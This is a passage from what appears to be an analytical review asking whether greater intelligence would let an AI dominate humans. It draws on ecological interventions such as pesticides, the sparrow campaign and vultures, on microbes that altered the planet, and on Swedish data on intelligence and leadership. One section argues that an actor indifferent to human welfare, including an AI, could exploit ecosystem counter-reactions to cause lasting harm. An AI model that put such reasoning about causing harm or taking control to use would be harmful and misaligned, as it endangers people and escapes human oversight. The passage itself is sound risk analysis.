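| No poison | 50 | 10 |
| Poison kills both species | 75 | 7.5 |
| Poison kills only the pest | 50 | 7.5 |
| Poison kills only the predator | 75 | 10 |

Pests increase in this model only because the poison also kills their predators. Even a poison that killed only the pest would not reduce its long-run average, because the predators would have less to eat and would decline until the pest recovered. The farmer may not notice this at first, because if both species start at their averages, spraying reduces the pest for a while before it increases.

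Volterra himself stated that the principle holds only while the prey can still replace their losses. Up to that limit, heavier spraying raises the average number of pests, which reaches 140 at k = 0.9. If k is above 1, both species die out.

The result might be an artefact of Volterra's very simple equations. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, found it in several other kinds of model, including simulations that track individual animals. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, proved a version for a broad class of equations but also found exceptions, including some cases where the prey's growth rate per head rises with their numbers, as may happen when they are scarce. Räz also notes that critics disputed the fishery statistics as early as 1927, so the principle is better supported than the observation that prompted it. More recently, Jarillo, Jupke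 and colleagues combined food-web models with field data from European streams and found that, other things equal, predators are more vulnerable to environmental change than their prey.

### Insecticide in Asian rice fields

The brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice plants, was a minor pest in tropical Asia until the 1960s. It became a major one after farmers adopted new rice varieties, used more fertiliser and sprayed regularly. According to India Environment Portal's *Tarnished terrain*, Indonesia lost over a million tonnes of rice to it in 1977, and in 1986 it infested about 200,000 hectares there despite heavy use of pesticides. Thailand's largest outbreak, in 1989–90, affected more than 400,000 hectares.

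These figures do not show that spraying caused the outbreaks, since dense planting and fertiliser also help the insect. *Insecticide-induced resurgence of the brown planthopper, Nilaparvata lugens, on rice varieties* (Reissig, Heinrichs and Valencia, 1982) gives better evidence from a field trial in the Philippines, which compared plots sprayed with the insecticide decamethrin to unsprayed plots. At the peak, sprayed plots of a susceptible rice variety had about 74 times as many planthoppers as unsprayed ones. The ratio was about 50 for a moderately resistant variety and 5 for a resistant one.

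The insecticide was toxic to the planthopper's predators, which probably explains part of the increase. Spiders hunt in the open, where the spray reaches them, while planthopper eggs are largely protected inside the rice plant. But the 74-fold increase is far larger than the one-half increase in the worked example. The trial measured a peak rather than a long-run average, and the loss of predators may not have been the only cause. Chelliah and Heinrichs (1980) cite evidence that low doses of insecticide can directly stimulate some pests to reproduce.

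The danger could have been known in advance. Chelliah and Heinrichs list studies from 1971, 1973 and 1977 that had documented the same effect in other crops, and Volterra's principle was half a century old. By the mid-1980s specialists understood the planthopper's case well, but governments were still subsidising the insecticides.

In 1986, after planthoppers had destroyed hundreds of thousands of hectares of rice on Java, Indonesia banned many insecticides for use on rice by presidential decree. The government also began teaching farmers to spare the pest's natural enemies. The programme reduced outbreaks, but after it ended in 1999, pesticide sellers marketed aggressively in the countryside and the outbreaks returned. Rice Today's *Letting nature manage its battles* reports that preventive spraying early in the season makes a planthopper outbreak ten times more likely. Farmers often spray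 then to control leaf-eating insects.

With more intelligence, people might have discovered the problem before 1977. But after 1986 they knew the solution and still abandoned it, so understanding planthoppers better would not have been enough.

### The sparrow campaign in China

In 1958 the Chinese government began a mass campaign against four pests: flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. Mao Zedong had included sparrows because farmers complained that the birds ate grain. People smashed nests and eggs, shot sparrows with slingshots, and beat pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years people had killed about two billion sparrows.

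Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young mostly insects. The worst famine in recorded history followed between 1959 and 1961, killing an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. Historians had long suspected that the campaign contributed to the famine, and *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the first rigorous estimate of how much.

Nobody had counted sparrows or insects county by county at the time, so Frank and colleagues used modern bird sightings and environmental data to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the campaign began. Before the campaign, harvests in the more suitable counties had not declined relative to the others. From 1958 to 1961, each standard deviation of extra suitability was associated with a fall of 5.3 percent in the rice harvest and 8.7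 percent in the wheat harvest. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and so are safer from locusts, did better in the more suitable counties. That fits the explanation, although farmers also had reason to plant sweet potatoes because the state did not requisition them.

Extrapolated to the whole country, these results imply that killing sparrows caused 19.6 percent of the famine's crop losses and 1.95 million deaths, or about 6.5 percent of all deaths in the famine.

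The estimate of deaths is less secure than the estimate of crop losses, because it assumes that the effect of suitability is linear and because the extra deaths cluster in 1960. Officials also contributed to the deaths by taking a larger share of the crop from the counties where it had fallen most, because they expected bigger harvests once the sparrows were gone. Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that the loss of sparrows alone would have caused all these deaths.

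The biologist Zhu Xi had warned the Chinese government of the danger beforehand. He told it that Frederick the Great tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import sparrows to replace them. Zhu asked for more research before a decision. Mao went ahead and took sparrows off the list of pests only in 1960, after scientists protested again. China then reportedly had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

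Zhu was right but lacked the authority to stop the campaign, so a cleverer biologist would have been in the same position. Greater intelligence would have helped only if it had made the biologist more persuasive or Mao a better judge of advice.

### India's vultures

India once had perhaps 50 million vultures. They could strip a cow's carcass to the bone in 40 minutes, and farmers relied on them to dispose of dead livestock. More than 95 percent of the vultures died in the second half of the 1990s.

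The cause was diclofenac, a painkiller that people had taken safely for decades. When its patent expired, Indian firms began making cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle. It did not harm the cattle, but vultures that ate even small residues in a carcass suffered kidney failure and died within weeks. With fewer vultures to eat them, carcasses rotted in fields and rivers. They also fed rats and stray dogs, which leave much of the flesh behind and spread diseases such as rabies.

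Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, compared death rates in districts that had been good vulture habitat with those in districts that had not. The two groups followed similar trends until 1993. After the vulture population collapsed, death rates in the districts that had been good habitat rose by 4.7 percent relative to the others, which implies an average of 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people.

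India's district records miss about half of all deaths, so the result depends on comparing changes over time instead of absolute numbers. If registration had improved faster in the vulture districts, the estimate would be too high, so Frank and Sudarshan controlled for each state's trend to guard against this. Another bias lowers the estimate, because most comparison districts also had some vultures to lose.

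Nobody foresaw this danger, though feeding meat from a treated cow to a few captive vultures would have exposed it. It was hard to think of that test because there are countless possible pairings of a drug with a wild species. A system that could predict how a chemical acts in different animals might have flagged the risk, so greater intelligence would more plausibly have helped here than in the other two disasters.

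Greater intelligence could also have shortened the search for the cause. Observers at one national park found in 1996 that half the nesting pairs of vultures had gone, and people suspected a new disease, pesticides or deliberate poisoning by Western countries. Researchers did not identify diclofenac as the cause until 2004. India banned its veterinary use in 2006, but the vultures have not recovered, and surveys up to 2018 found that farmers still used the drug widely, partly by buying doses meant for people.

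### Interventions that worked

If ecosystems always punished interference, attempts to suppress a species would regularly fail. Two large campaigns against insects show that they can succeed.

The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect from South America, reached central Africa by accident in the early 1970s. It had no effective enemies there and spread across the continent, destroying up to 80 percent of the crop in badly affected fields. Cassava was a staple food for some 200 million people. Researchers looked for the insect's natural enemies in its original home, but the first ones they found came from a closely related mealybug and would not breed on this one. In 1981 they found the right mealybug in Paraguay, along with a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in it. The wasp's larvae eat the mealybug from the inside.

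After tests in quarantine, a team led by the entomologist Hans Herren released the wasps in Nigeria later that year. Within about a decade the wasps had spread through most of Africa's cassava-growing area, and the mealybug had become a minor pest in most places. According to published estimates, the benefits were at least 150 times the cost.

Volterra's equations help explain why this worked. The pest's average population is m/c, so an enemy twice as good at turning pests into offspring halves it. Insecticide raises m, whereas Herren's team supplied a wasp with a high c. The wasp was also safe to release because it depends almost entirely on this one mealybug, unlike the cane toad, which eats nearly anything it can swallow.

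The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. The American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed to eliminate it by releasing huge numbers of factory-bred males sterilized by radiation. Females usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

Suppose a wild population has a million males and would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. If the factory releases nine million sterile males per generation, only one mating in ten is fertile, and the number of wild males halves to 500,000. In the next generation only about one mating in 19 is fertile, and the number falls to about 132,000. It then drops to about 9,500, 50, and finally zero. Insecticide kills roughly the same share of a population however small it gets, but sterile males become more effective as wild ones become rarer, and they harm no other species.

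The United States eliminated the screwworm fly in 1966, and later campaigns pushed it south through Mexico and Central America to a barrier of sterile flies in Panama. One known side effect was a large increase in deer in Texas, because the fly had killed many of their fawns. This counter-reaction was mild and did not undo the campaign.

The fly has since returned. Cases surged in Panama in 2023 and spread north. FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026) reported more than 29,000 cases in Mexico since November 2024 and dated the first case of the current American outbreak, in a Texas calf, to 3 June 2026. By 29 November, the United States had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Officials counted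 94 of these cases as inactive, but *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the term describes only the individual animal and that flies may remain in the area.

Releasing sterile flies still works, as it did against a smaller outbreak in Florida in 2016–17, but it has to continue for as long as the fly survives nearby. The fly had survived in South America and on some Caribbean islands, and KEDT lists more movement of animals, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance among the reasons it spread. After the fly disappeared from Mexico, the country had also closed a factory that could produce about 500 million sterile flies a week. Officials are now releasing sterile flies again.

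### Whether counter-reactions restrain a capable actor

These cases don't show how often interventions backfire, because dramatic failures are easier to remember than quiet successes. People have tried more than 1,500 times to eradicate rats, goats and other invasive vertebrates from islands, and nearly nine in ten attempts succeeded. Controlling one insect by importing another is harder. Entomologists have counted over 6,000 such introductions, and only about one in ten brought a pest under satisfactory control. Most of the other imported insects failed to establish themselves or had too little effect, which is not the same as backfiring.

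The successful campaigns relied on detailed knowledge of a single species, such as which wasp attacks it or how often its females mate. The disasters came from broad measures taken without considering what else would die. This somewhat supports INCREASE, since an actor that understands an ecosystem better can intervene more precisely. It does not support SUFFICIENCY, because people in China and Indonesia already had the relevant knowledge, and the screwworm came back to countries that knew how to get rid of it.

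A counter-reaction limits an actor when it damages something the actor needs. The campaign left Chinese leaders with less grain when they had wanted more, but Mao stayed in power while villagers starved. The firms that sold diclofenac did not bear the consequences of the deaths that followed either. An AI indifferent to human welfare would have a reason to avoid such damage only if it threatened something the AI used, such as the human industry that ran its machines. Otherwise, a counter-reaction would add to the harm without weakening the AI.

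An actor that wants to cause harm can even benefit from an ecosystem's counter-reactions. Removing the predators of crop-eating insects may be enough to ruin a harvest, whereas increasing one requires getting many things right. The damage can also continue after the actor no longer wants it. Vultures usually raise at most one chick a year, so even if every Indian farmer stopped using diclofenac tomorrow, the birds would need decades to return to their former numbers.

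## Microbes and plants that changed the planet without aiming to

Microbes and plants altered the whole planet long before people existed, and some writers conclude that mindless life shapes the world at least as much as agents do. "Microbes run this world. We just live in it," the geochemist Daniel Rothman says in Scientific American's *The Largest Extinction in Earth’s History May Have Been Caused by Microbes*.

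### How cyanobacteria put oxygen into the air

For nearly half of its history, the Earth had almost no oxygen in its atmosphere. About 2.4 billion years ago, the level rose from less than 0.001 percent of today's to between 1 and 10 percent, according to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021). Geologists can see the change in rocks. Grains of pyrite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, occur in river deposits from before the rise but not in later ones, and sediments full of red rust became common only afterwards.

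The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight. It built up as follows:

1. Older photosynthetic bacteria took the electrons they needed from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to take them from water, which is far more plentiful, and released oxygen as waste.
2. Most of this oxygen soon disappeared, because other microbes used it up when they ate dead cyanobacteria. Some remained only where sediment buried the dead cells first.
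3. The remainder reacted with iron, volcanic gases and methane, which other microbes produced.
4. Over hundreds of millions of years, the Earth's interior released less of the material that consumes oxygen, so more of the oxygen survived.
5. Some of it then formed an ozone layer. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that drives the reactions between methane and oxygen, so oxygen lasted longer, which allowed still more to build up.

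Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025) simulated this history in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*. In their model, the final step makes an oxygen molecule last about a thousand times longer, so a slow increase in oxygen turns into a jump.

*Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* cites chemical evidence that microbes were producing oxygen up to 600 million years before the jump in atmospheric oxygen, and some genetic estimates go back further. Horne and colleagues were surprised to find that the earlier cyanobacteria appear in the model, the longer the delay lasts. Geology largely determined when oxygen accumulated, because cyanobacteria need phosphorus, which comes mainly from the weathering of continents, and the early Earth had little land above water.

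Olejarz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling the competition between cyanobacteria and the older bacteria that used iron. Let f be the supply of iron, p the supply of phosphate and c the rate at which cyanobacteria reproduce. The older bacteria stay dominant as long as

f − p > (c + 1)(c − 1)/c

With p = 80 and c = 10, the right-hand side is 9.9, so the older bacteria lose their dominance once the iron supply falls below 89.9. In one version of the model, the change is hard to reverse because the oxygen rusts the iron that the older bacteria need. By the same equations, the iron supply would then have to rise above about 98.8 before they could return. A takeover can therefore be sudden and lasting even though none of the organisms aims for it.

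*Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* counts at least three, and possibly four, global ice ages around the time oxygen levels rose, though it describes the causal link as obscure. Oxygen may have destroyed much of the methane, a strong greenhouse gas that had kept the planet warm. The microbes of the time left too few fossils to show whether oxygen also poisoned most existing life, as writers often claim. Much later, oxygen made complex animals possible.

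### A microbe and the end-Permian extinction

The worst extinction in the fossil record happened about 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian. It killed off more than 90 percent of marine species and about 75 percent of those on land. Most geologists attribute it to enormous volcanic eruptions in Siberia. Rothman, Fournier and colleagues (2014), in *Methanogenic burst in the end-Permian carbon cycle*, proposed that a microbe called *Methanosarcina* caused much of the damage.

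In one account, *Methanosarcina* acquired genes from a bacterium that let it turn acetate, a product of decay, into methane more efficiently than its relatives could. The seabed held a large stock of organic matter, so the microbe multiplied. Its methane used up oxygen as it turned into carbon dioxide, which warmed the climate and made the oceans more acidic.

Their main evidence is the way carbon built up in the sea. They inferred this from carbon isotopes in Chinese and Austrian rocks, and found that the increase was probably faster than exponential. They suggest that the more methane the microbes produced, the more habitat they had and the faster each one worked. If A is the total methane produced, both effects together give roughly

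dA/dt = kA², and so A = 1/(k(T − t))

where k is a constant and T is the time of the peak extinction. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total doubles between 100,000 and 50,000 years before the peak, and again in the next 25,000 years. The formula becomes infinite at T, so real growth must have stopped sooner. Rothman and colleagues argue that eruptions would have added carbon at a steady or falling rate instead.

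As further evidence, they used differences between the genes of living microbes to estimate that the common ancestor of the acetate-using *Methanosarcina* lived 240 million years ago, give or take 41 million. They also point to nickel, which methane-producing microbes need. Its concentration in the Chinese rocks rose to as much as seven times the later level just before the carbon signal's steepest change. They think the nickel came from the Siberian eruptions, which would make the volcanoes a catalyst.

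Each piece of evidence has weaknesses. In *Massive and rapid predominantly volcanic CO2 emission during the end-Permian mass extinction*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2021) note that the timing of events at the main Chinese site is hard to reconstruct because it gained less than a centimetre of sediment per thousand years. They fitted a climate model to Norwegian deposits that grew more than 20 times as fast. In the best fit, 53 to 77 percent of the carbon came from volcanoes, and most or all of the rest came from coal and old organic matter in the rocks. They allow that rapid decay in the ocean may have contributed, so microbes could still have played a smaller role. *High temperature methane emissions from Large Igneous Provinces* offers another rival explanation, in which magma heated underground oil and released methane without microbes.

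The genetic date is compatible with the hypothesis but too imprecise to confirm it. *Horizontal transfer of matrix metalloproteinase genes links early animal and microbial evolution* gives a new estimate of about 260 million years under one model. The averages across all the models range from 222 to 346 million years, while the extinction took less than 100,000 years.

In 2014, the geochemist Lee Kump objected that Rothman's team had studied rocks from only one region and should look for the same nickel signal around the world. *Global nickel anomaly links Siberian Traps eruptions* has since reported similar peaks elsewhere. Li, Grasby and colleagues (2021), in *Nickel isotopes link Siberian Traps aerosol particles to the end-Permian mass extinction*, found nickel in Arctic Canada with an isotopic signature like that of volcanic ores, which supports a Siberian source. But they caution that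 the Chinese peak may have formed later, inside the sediment.

PBS's *Did microbes cause the worst mass extinction ever* reports that the palaeobiologist Douglas Erwin called the original evidence "hardly conclusive", and that still seems fair. Whether microbes or volcanoes were responsible matters little to the question of whether great harm requires intelligence, because neither has goals.

### Plants and the Late Devonian extinction

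*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, disputes a version of the dominance argument in which more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. It argues that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Its example is the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, when the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

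A common explanation is that the roots of the first forests broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae then bloomed, and as they rotted they used up the oxygen in shallow water. Plants also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which would have cooled the climate. Geologists still debate how much plants and volcanoes each contributed to the extinction.

Richards and colleagues add that they know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one extinct. This overlooks the rats that people carried to islands, which have probably driven many snails and large insects extinct. But they are right that extinctions usually result from changes in the environment, and that a species can cause such a change without being intelligent.

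Defenders of the dominance argument can accept this for most of the Earth's history but reply that the last 100,000 years are different in kind. They say that most gaps in intelligence between species are too small to outweigh advantages such as numbers or poison, but that the gap between humans and other animals is large enough. For example, people nearly exterminated some kinds of rhinoceros just for their horns.

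The reply is reasonable, because a Devonian fish could neither find out why the water was losing oxygen nor do anything about the forests. Its small advantage in intelligence over a tree was therefore no use. This makes the extinction weak evidence about what happens when one party can investigate a threat and act on it. But the reply, like the dominance argument, relies on a single species, humans.

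### How the human record compares

People make up a tiny share of the mass of living things on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies in *The biomass distribution on Earth* to estimate how much carbon each group of living things contains.

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 (uncertain by a factor of ten) |
| All animals | 2 |
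| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

By these figures, bacteria outweigh people more than a thousandfold, although the true ratio could be closer to one hundred or ten thousand. Bar-On and colleagues think it about 90 percent likely that plants are the heaviest group. Salon's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk are wrong*, which argues that bacteria are smarter than AI, is therefore probably wrong that bacteria outweigh all plants and animals combined. About 90 percent of bacterial mass is deep underground, where the cells live so slowly that they may take thousands of years to replace themselves.

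Mass is a poor guide to influence, however. Humans make up about 0.01 percent of living matter, yet Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. They also estimate that the mass of wild land mammals has fallen to about a seventh of what it was before people helped wipe out many of the largest species.

Humans also change the planet much faster than cyanobacteria did. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute compared the dry mass of all living things with the mass of everything people have made and still use, which is mostly concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt. In 1900 the human-made mass was about 3 percent of the living mass. The two became equal in about 2020, give or take six years, at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes each.

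Nitrogen is a closer comparison because people and microbes do the same thing to it. Most organisms cannot use nitrogen from the air until something "fixes" it by turning it into compounds such as ammonia. Bacteria have done this for at least 3.2 billion years. The chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and the first factory opened in 1913. Within about a century, fertiliser factories, engines and nitrogen-fixing crops were fixing roughly as much nitrogen each year as all natural processes.

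People now release carbon about twice as fast as the highest rate that Cui and colleagues infer for the end-Permian extinction. But the total released then was around 36,000 billion tonnes, about fifty times what people have emitted so far.

These changes differ in how far anyone intended them. Haber wanted to make ammonia and farmers wanted bigger harvests, and the factories would not exist if they had wanted something else. But nobody intended fertiliser to wash into rivers, feed algae and leave parts of the sea without oxygen, an effect the first forests may also have had. The Stone Age hunters who helped to exterminate the mammoths probably did not plan to do so either. A large part of humanity's effect on the planet is therefore as unplanned as that of cyanobacteria, and only the intended part shows that intelligence gives control.

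Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere but did not control how much stayed there. According to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, oxygen rose to between 1 and 40 percent of today's level and then apparently collapsed before 2.06 billion years ago. It then stayed far below today's level for more than a billion years.

### Whether microbes are mindless

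Some biologists would object that microbes are not mindless, since bacteria can coordinate through a process called quorum sensing. *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives inside a small Hawaiian squid, glows only when its cells are densely packed. Each cell releases a signalling molecule that drifts away in open water but accumulates in the squid's light organ until it switches on the genes for producing light. The molecule also makes the cells produce more of it, so the whole population lights up together. Some disease-causing bacteria time the release of their toxins in a similar way.

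In quorum sensing, each cell only responds to the concentration of a signal molecule, although the word "quorum" suggests a vote. In 2002 the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield argued that the system may have evolved to let a cell detect whether the substances it releases will stay nearby or be lost, rather than to count neighbours. That would be useful even to a cell on its own.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that spreads out as a web of tubes, can solve harder problems. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a maze and put food at two points. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and left a thick tube along the shortest route. Ten years later, Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and others laid out food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo, and the mould connected it with a network about as efficient and robust as the real railway.

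A simple rule can produce this behaviour: tubes that carry more fluid grow wider, and the others shrink. Suppose that two tubes join the same two pieces of food. Let D be how easily fluid passes through a tube, L its length and q the pressure difference between its ends. The flow is then Dq/L, and a simplified form of Tero's model is

dD/dt = Dq/L − D = D(q/L − 1)

Suppose the short tube has length 1 and the long one length 2. The short tube stops changing when the pressure q is 1. The long tube's growth rate is then 1/2 − 1, or −0.5, so it shrinks and eventually disappears. The slime mould finds the shorter route without any part of it comparing the two.

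That doesn't prove the slime mould lacks cognition, because a human brain also consists of cells that follow local rules. Researchers such as Pamela Lyon and Michael Levin argue that sensing, memory and decision-making began long before brains, a view called basal cognition. They can point to the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which compares the food around it now with the food a few seconds ago and changes direction less often when the amount is rising. The writer in Salon also credits bacteria with "true agency".

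Critics such as the philosopher Fred Adams reply that responding usefully to information does not amount to thinking. A thermostat also detects a difference and acts to reduce it, they argue, and a definition of cognition that includes thermostats explains little. Defenders of bacterial cognition answer that a bacterium, unlike a thermostat, keeps itself alive and has something at stake. Part of this dispute is about what "cognition" means, and the experiments can't settle that part.

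Even if microbes have minds, they didn't control the oxygenation of the Earth. At most, a cyanobacterium has aims such as reaching light. It can't learn what the whole atmosphere is made of, let alone prefer a different mixture. The result depended on chemistry, phosphorus and the gases coming out of the Earth, not on any such aim.

### Influence and control over the ozone layer

Living things have changed the ozone layer both unintentionally and deliberately. Cyanobacteria made it possible by releasing oxygen, and in the twentieth century people damaged it, also unintentionally, with chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production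 of the gases. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The recovery is an example of control because it depends on what people wanted and on their ability to trace the damage to its cause. Governments also had to agree and manufacturers needed substitutes they could sell, so understanding the cause was not enough. People understand the warming effect of carbon dioxide at least as well, but its concentration is still rising.

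## Intelligence against wealth, position and numbers

DECISIVENESS is the claim that a large lead in intelligence outweighs every other advantage a rival might have. The best evidence for or against it therefore comes from contests in which one side is smarter and the other has more money, authority or soldiers. Such contests are common in human societies, but no person leads another in intelligence by nearly as much as a superintelligence would lead people.

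### Intelligence, income and office

Grace gives a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The extra income is useful, but it doesn't put them in charge. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who become very successful through cognitive ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it. Engineers and scientists, who use it to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous.

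Sweden has unusually good data on this question because its army tested nearly all young men for decades. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. A written test measured reasoning on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.9. Psychologists then interviewed the men who had scored at least 5 and rated them for leadership.

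| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings in 2011 (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

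In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI would be better suited to engineering than to ruling. They expect AI's main advantage over people to be its ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which IQ tests roughly measure in humans. If leading companies or countries depended mainly on that skill, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. But Swedish members of parliament and heads of large companies are less than one standard deviation above average.

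However, smarter men in the same data tend to rise further in politics. The average cognitive score was 5.5 for candidates who failed to win a council seat, 5.9 for councillors, and higher still for mayors and members of parliament. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, and this lead was about 70 percent as large as their lead over the population, so family background can explain only part of the latter. This fits INCREASE, the claim that more intelligence gives more control when other things are equal. The comparison with doctors is less informative, because most doctors never stood for parliament and medical schools choose their students largely by academic results.

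*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2016) used similar records for 1.3 million Swedish men to study business leaders. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability and the top 0.1 percent for income. On a weighted combination of cognitive ability, personality and height, he was in the top 5 percent. But for each such executive, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of these traits and did not get a job like his during the seven years of the study.

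Inherited position also made up for some lack of ability. Chief executives who belonged to the company's founding family, but were not founders themselves, scored particularly low for their profession. Adams and colleagues suggest that connections and early experience of business may help them compensate.

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence keeps rising with pay at the very top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found a strong link between test scores and wages among 59,000 Swedish men. But above €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no plateau in comparable Finnish data. The average score rose more and more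 steeply towards the top, and 29 percent of the best-paid 1 percent had the highest possible score. Terviö could not explain the difference between the two countries.

### What the IQs of leaders can show

Even if intelligence matters a great deal, we should not expect leaders to be geniuses. Suppose success is the sum of five traits, such as intelligence, charm, energy, inherited wealth and luck. Suppose also that these traits matter equally, vary independently and each have a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

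A person who is one in a million for success is about 4.75 SDs above average on the total of the five traits. The total has an SD of 2.24 points, so this person is 10.6 points above average, or about 2.1 points per trait. Roughly one person in 60 is that intelligent. Someone who is one in a million for intelligence is probably ordinary on the other four traits and so ends up far less successful.

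Barak and Edelman's test is therefore too strict. For the leaders in this example to average three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and success would have to be about 0.63. If intelligence is one of five equally important traits, the correlation is only 0.45.

The Swedish data suggest that intelligence matters less than in the example. The top 17 percent begins 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1 percent begins 3.1 above it. If success means income and both traits follow a bell curve, the figures for the median chief executive in Adams and colleagues' data imply a correlation of about 0.95/3.1, or 0.31. Intelligence would then account for roughly a tenth of the variation in success instead of a fifth. This calculation is rough because companies do not choose executives by income.

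The example also shows why it is risky to extend these results to machines. Someone 10.6 SDs above average in intelligence and average in everything else would match the one-in-a-million leader. But on a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 SDs above the mean, so no human career could show how a 10.6 SD lead would affect outcomes.

Intelligence might be worth much less than this sum implies. If success is closer to the product of the five traits, a value near zero for any one of them ruins the result, and no amount of intelligence will help someone whom nobody is willing to deal with. Data from people cannot easily distinguish a sum from a product, because most people have some of every trait.

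Defenders of the dominance argument often make a similar point, that the human range is narrow. They say all humans have nearly the same brain, so other differences easily outweigh the small differences in ability. Grace doubts that the range is so narrow. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while the gap between amateur and random play is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points. Programs played at an amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Her example shows that people can differ widely in a skill they practise, but it is weaker evidence about general cognitive ability. Chess programs have also since surpassed the best human by hundreds of points.

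### Authority and trust

Adams and colleagues found that cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive in Sweden better than height did, though personality predicted it better than either. Patel, who writes that "the physicists are not running the world," suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. That guess appears to be wrong for Swedish chief executives, but Patel's larger point, that power comes mainly from authority and trust, does not depend on it.

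In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses examples from the Second World War to argue that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs and the mathematicians who broke German codes helped the Allies to win, but none of them gained much political power, which stayed with Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman. Their ideas were also useless without uranium plants and radio listening stations, which took a government's resources to build and run.

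Most of these scientists were not looking for power, which weakens the example. The physicist Leo Szilard is a better test because he did try to influence policy. In 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Roosevelt about nuclear weapons and led to the first American research on them. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without offering terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed it, but it apparently never reached the president. Szilard was just as intelligent in 1945, but by then he was opposing officials who already had the bomb and no longer needed his advice.

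Persuasion is one way for an intelligent party to gain authority it lacks. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion, which they compare to talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But adults do get bones away from dogs, usually by offering something better, so the comparison shows the limits of argument more than those of intelligence.

Intelligence may also bring more power to a group than to its members. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a nation's average IQ is much more strongly related to its success than a person's IQ is to their income. Critics object that many national IQ estimates come from small or unrepresentative samples, and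 that wealth raises scores through better schooling and nutrition.

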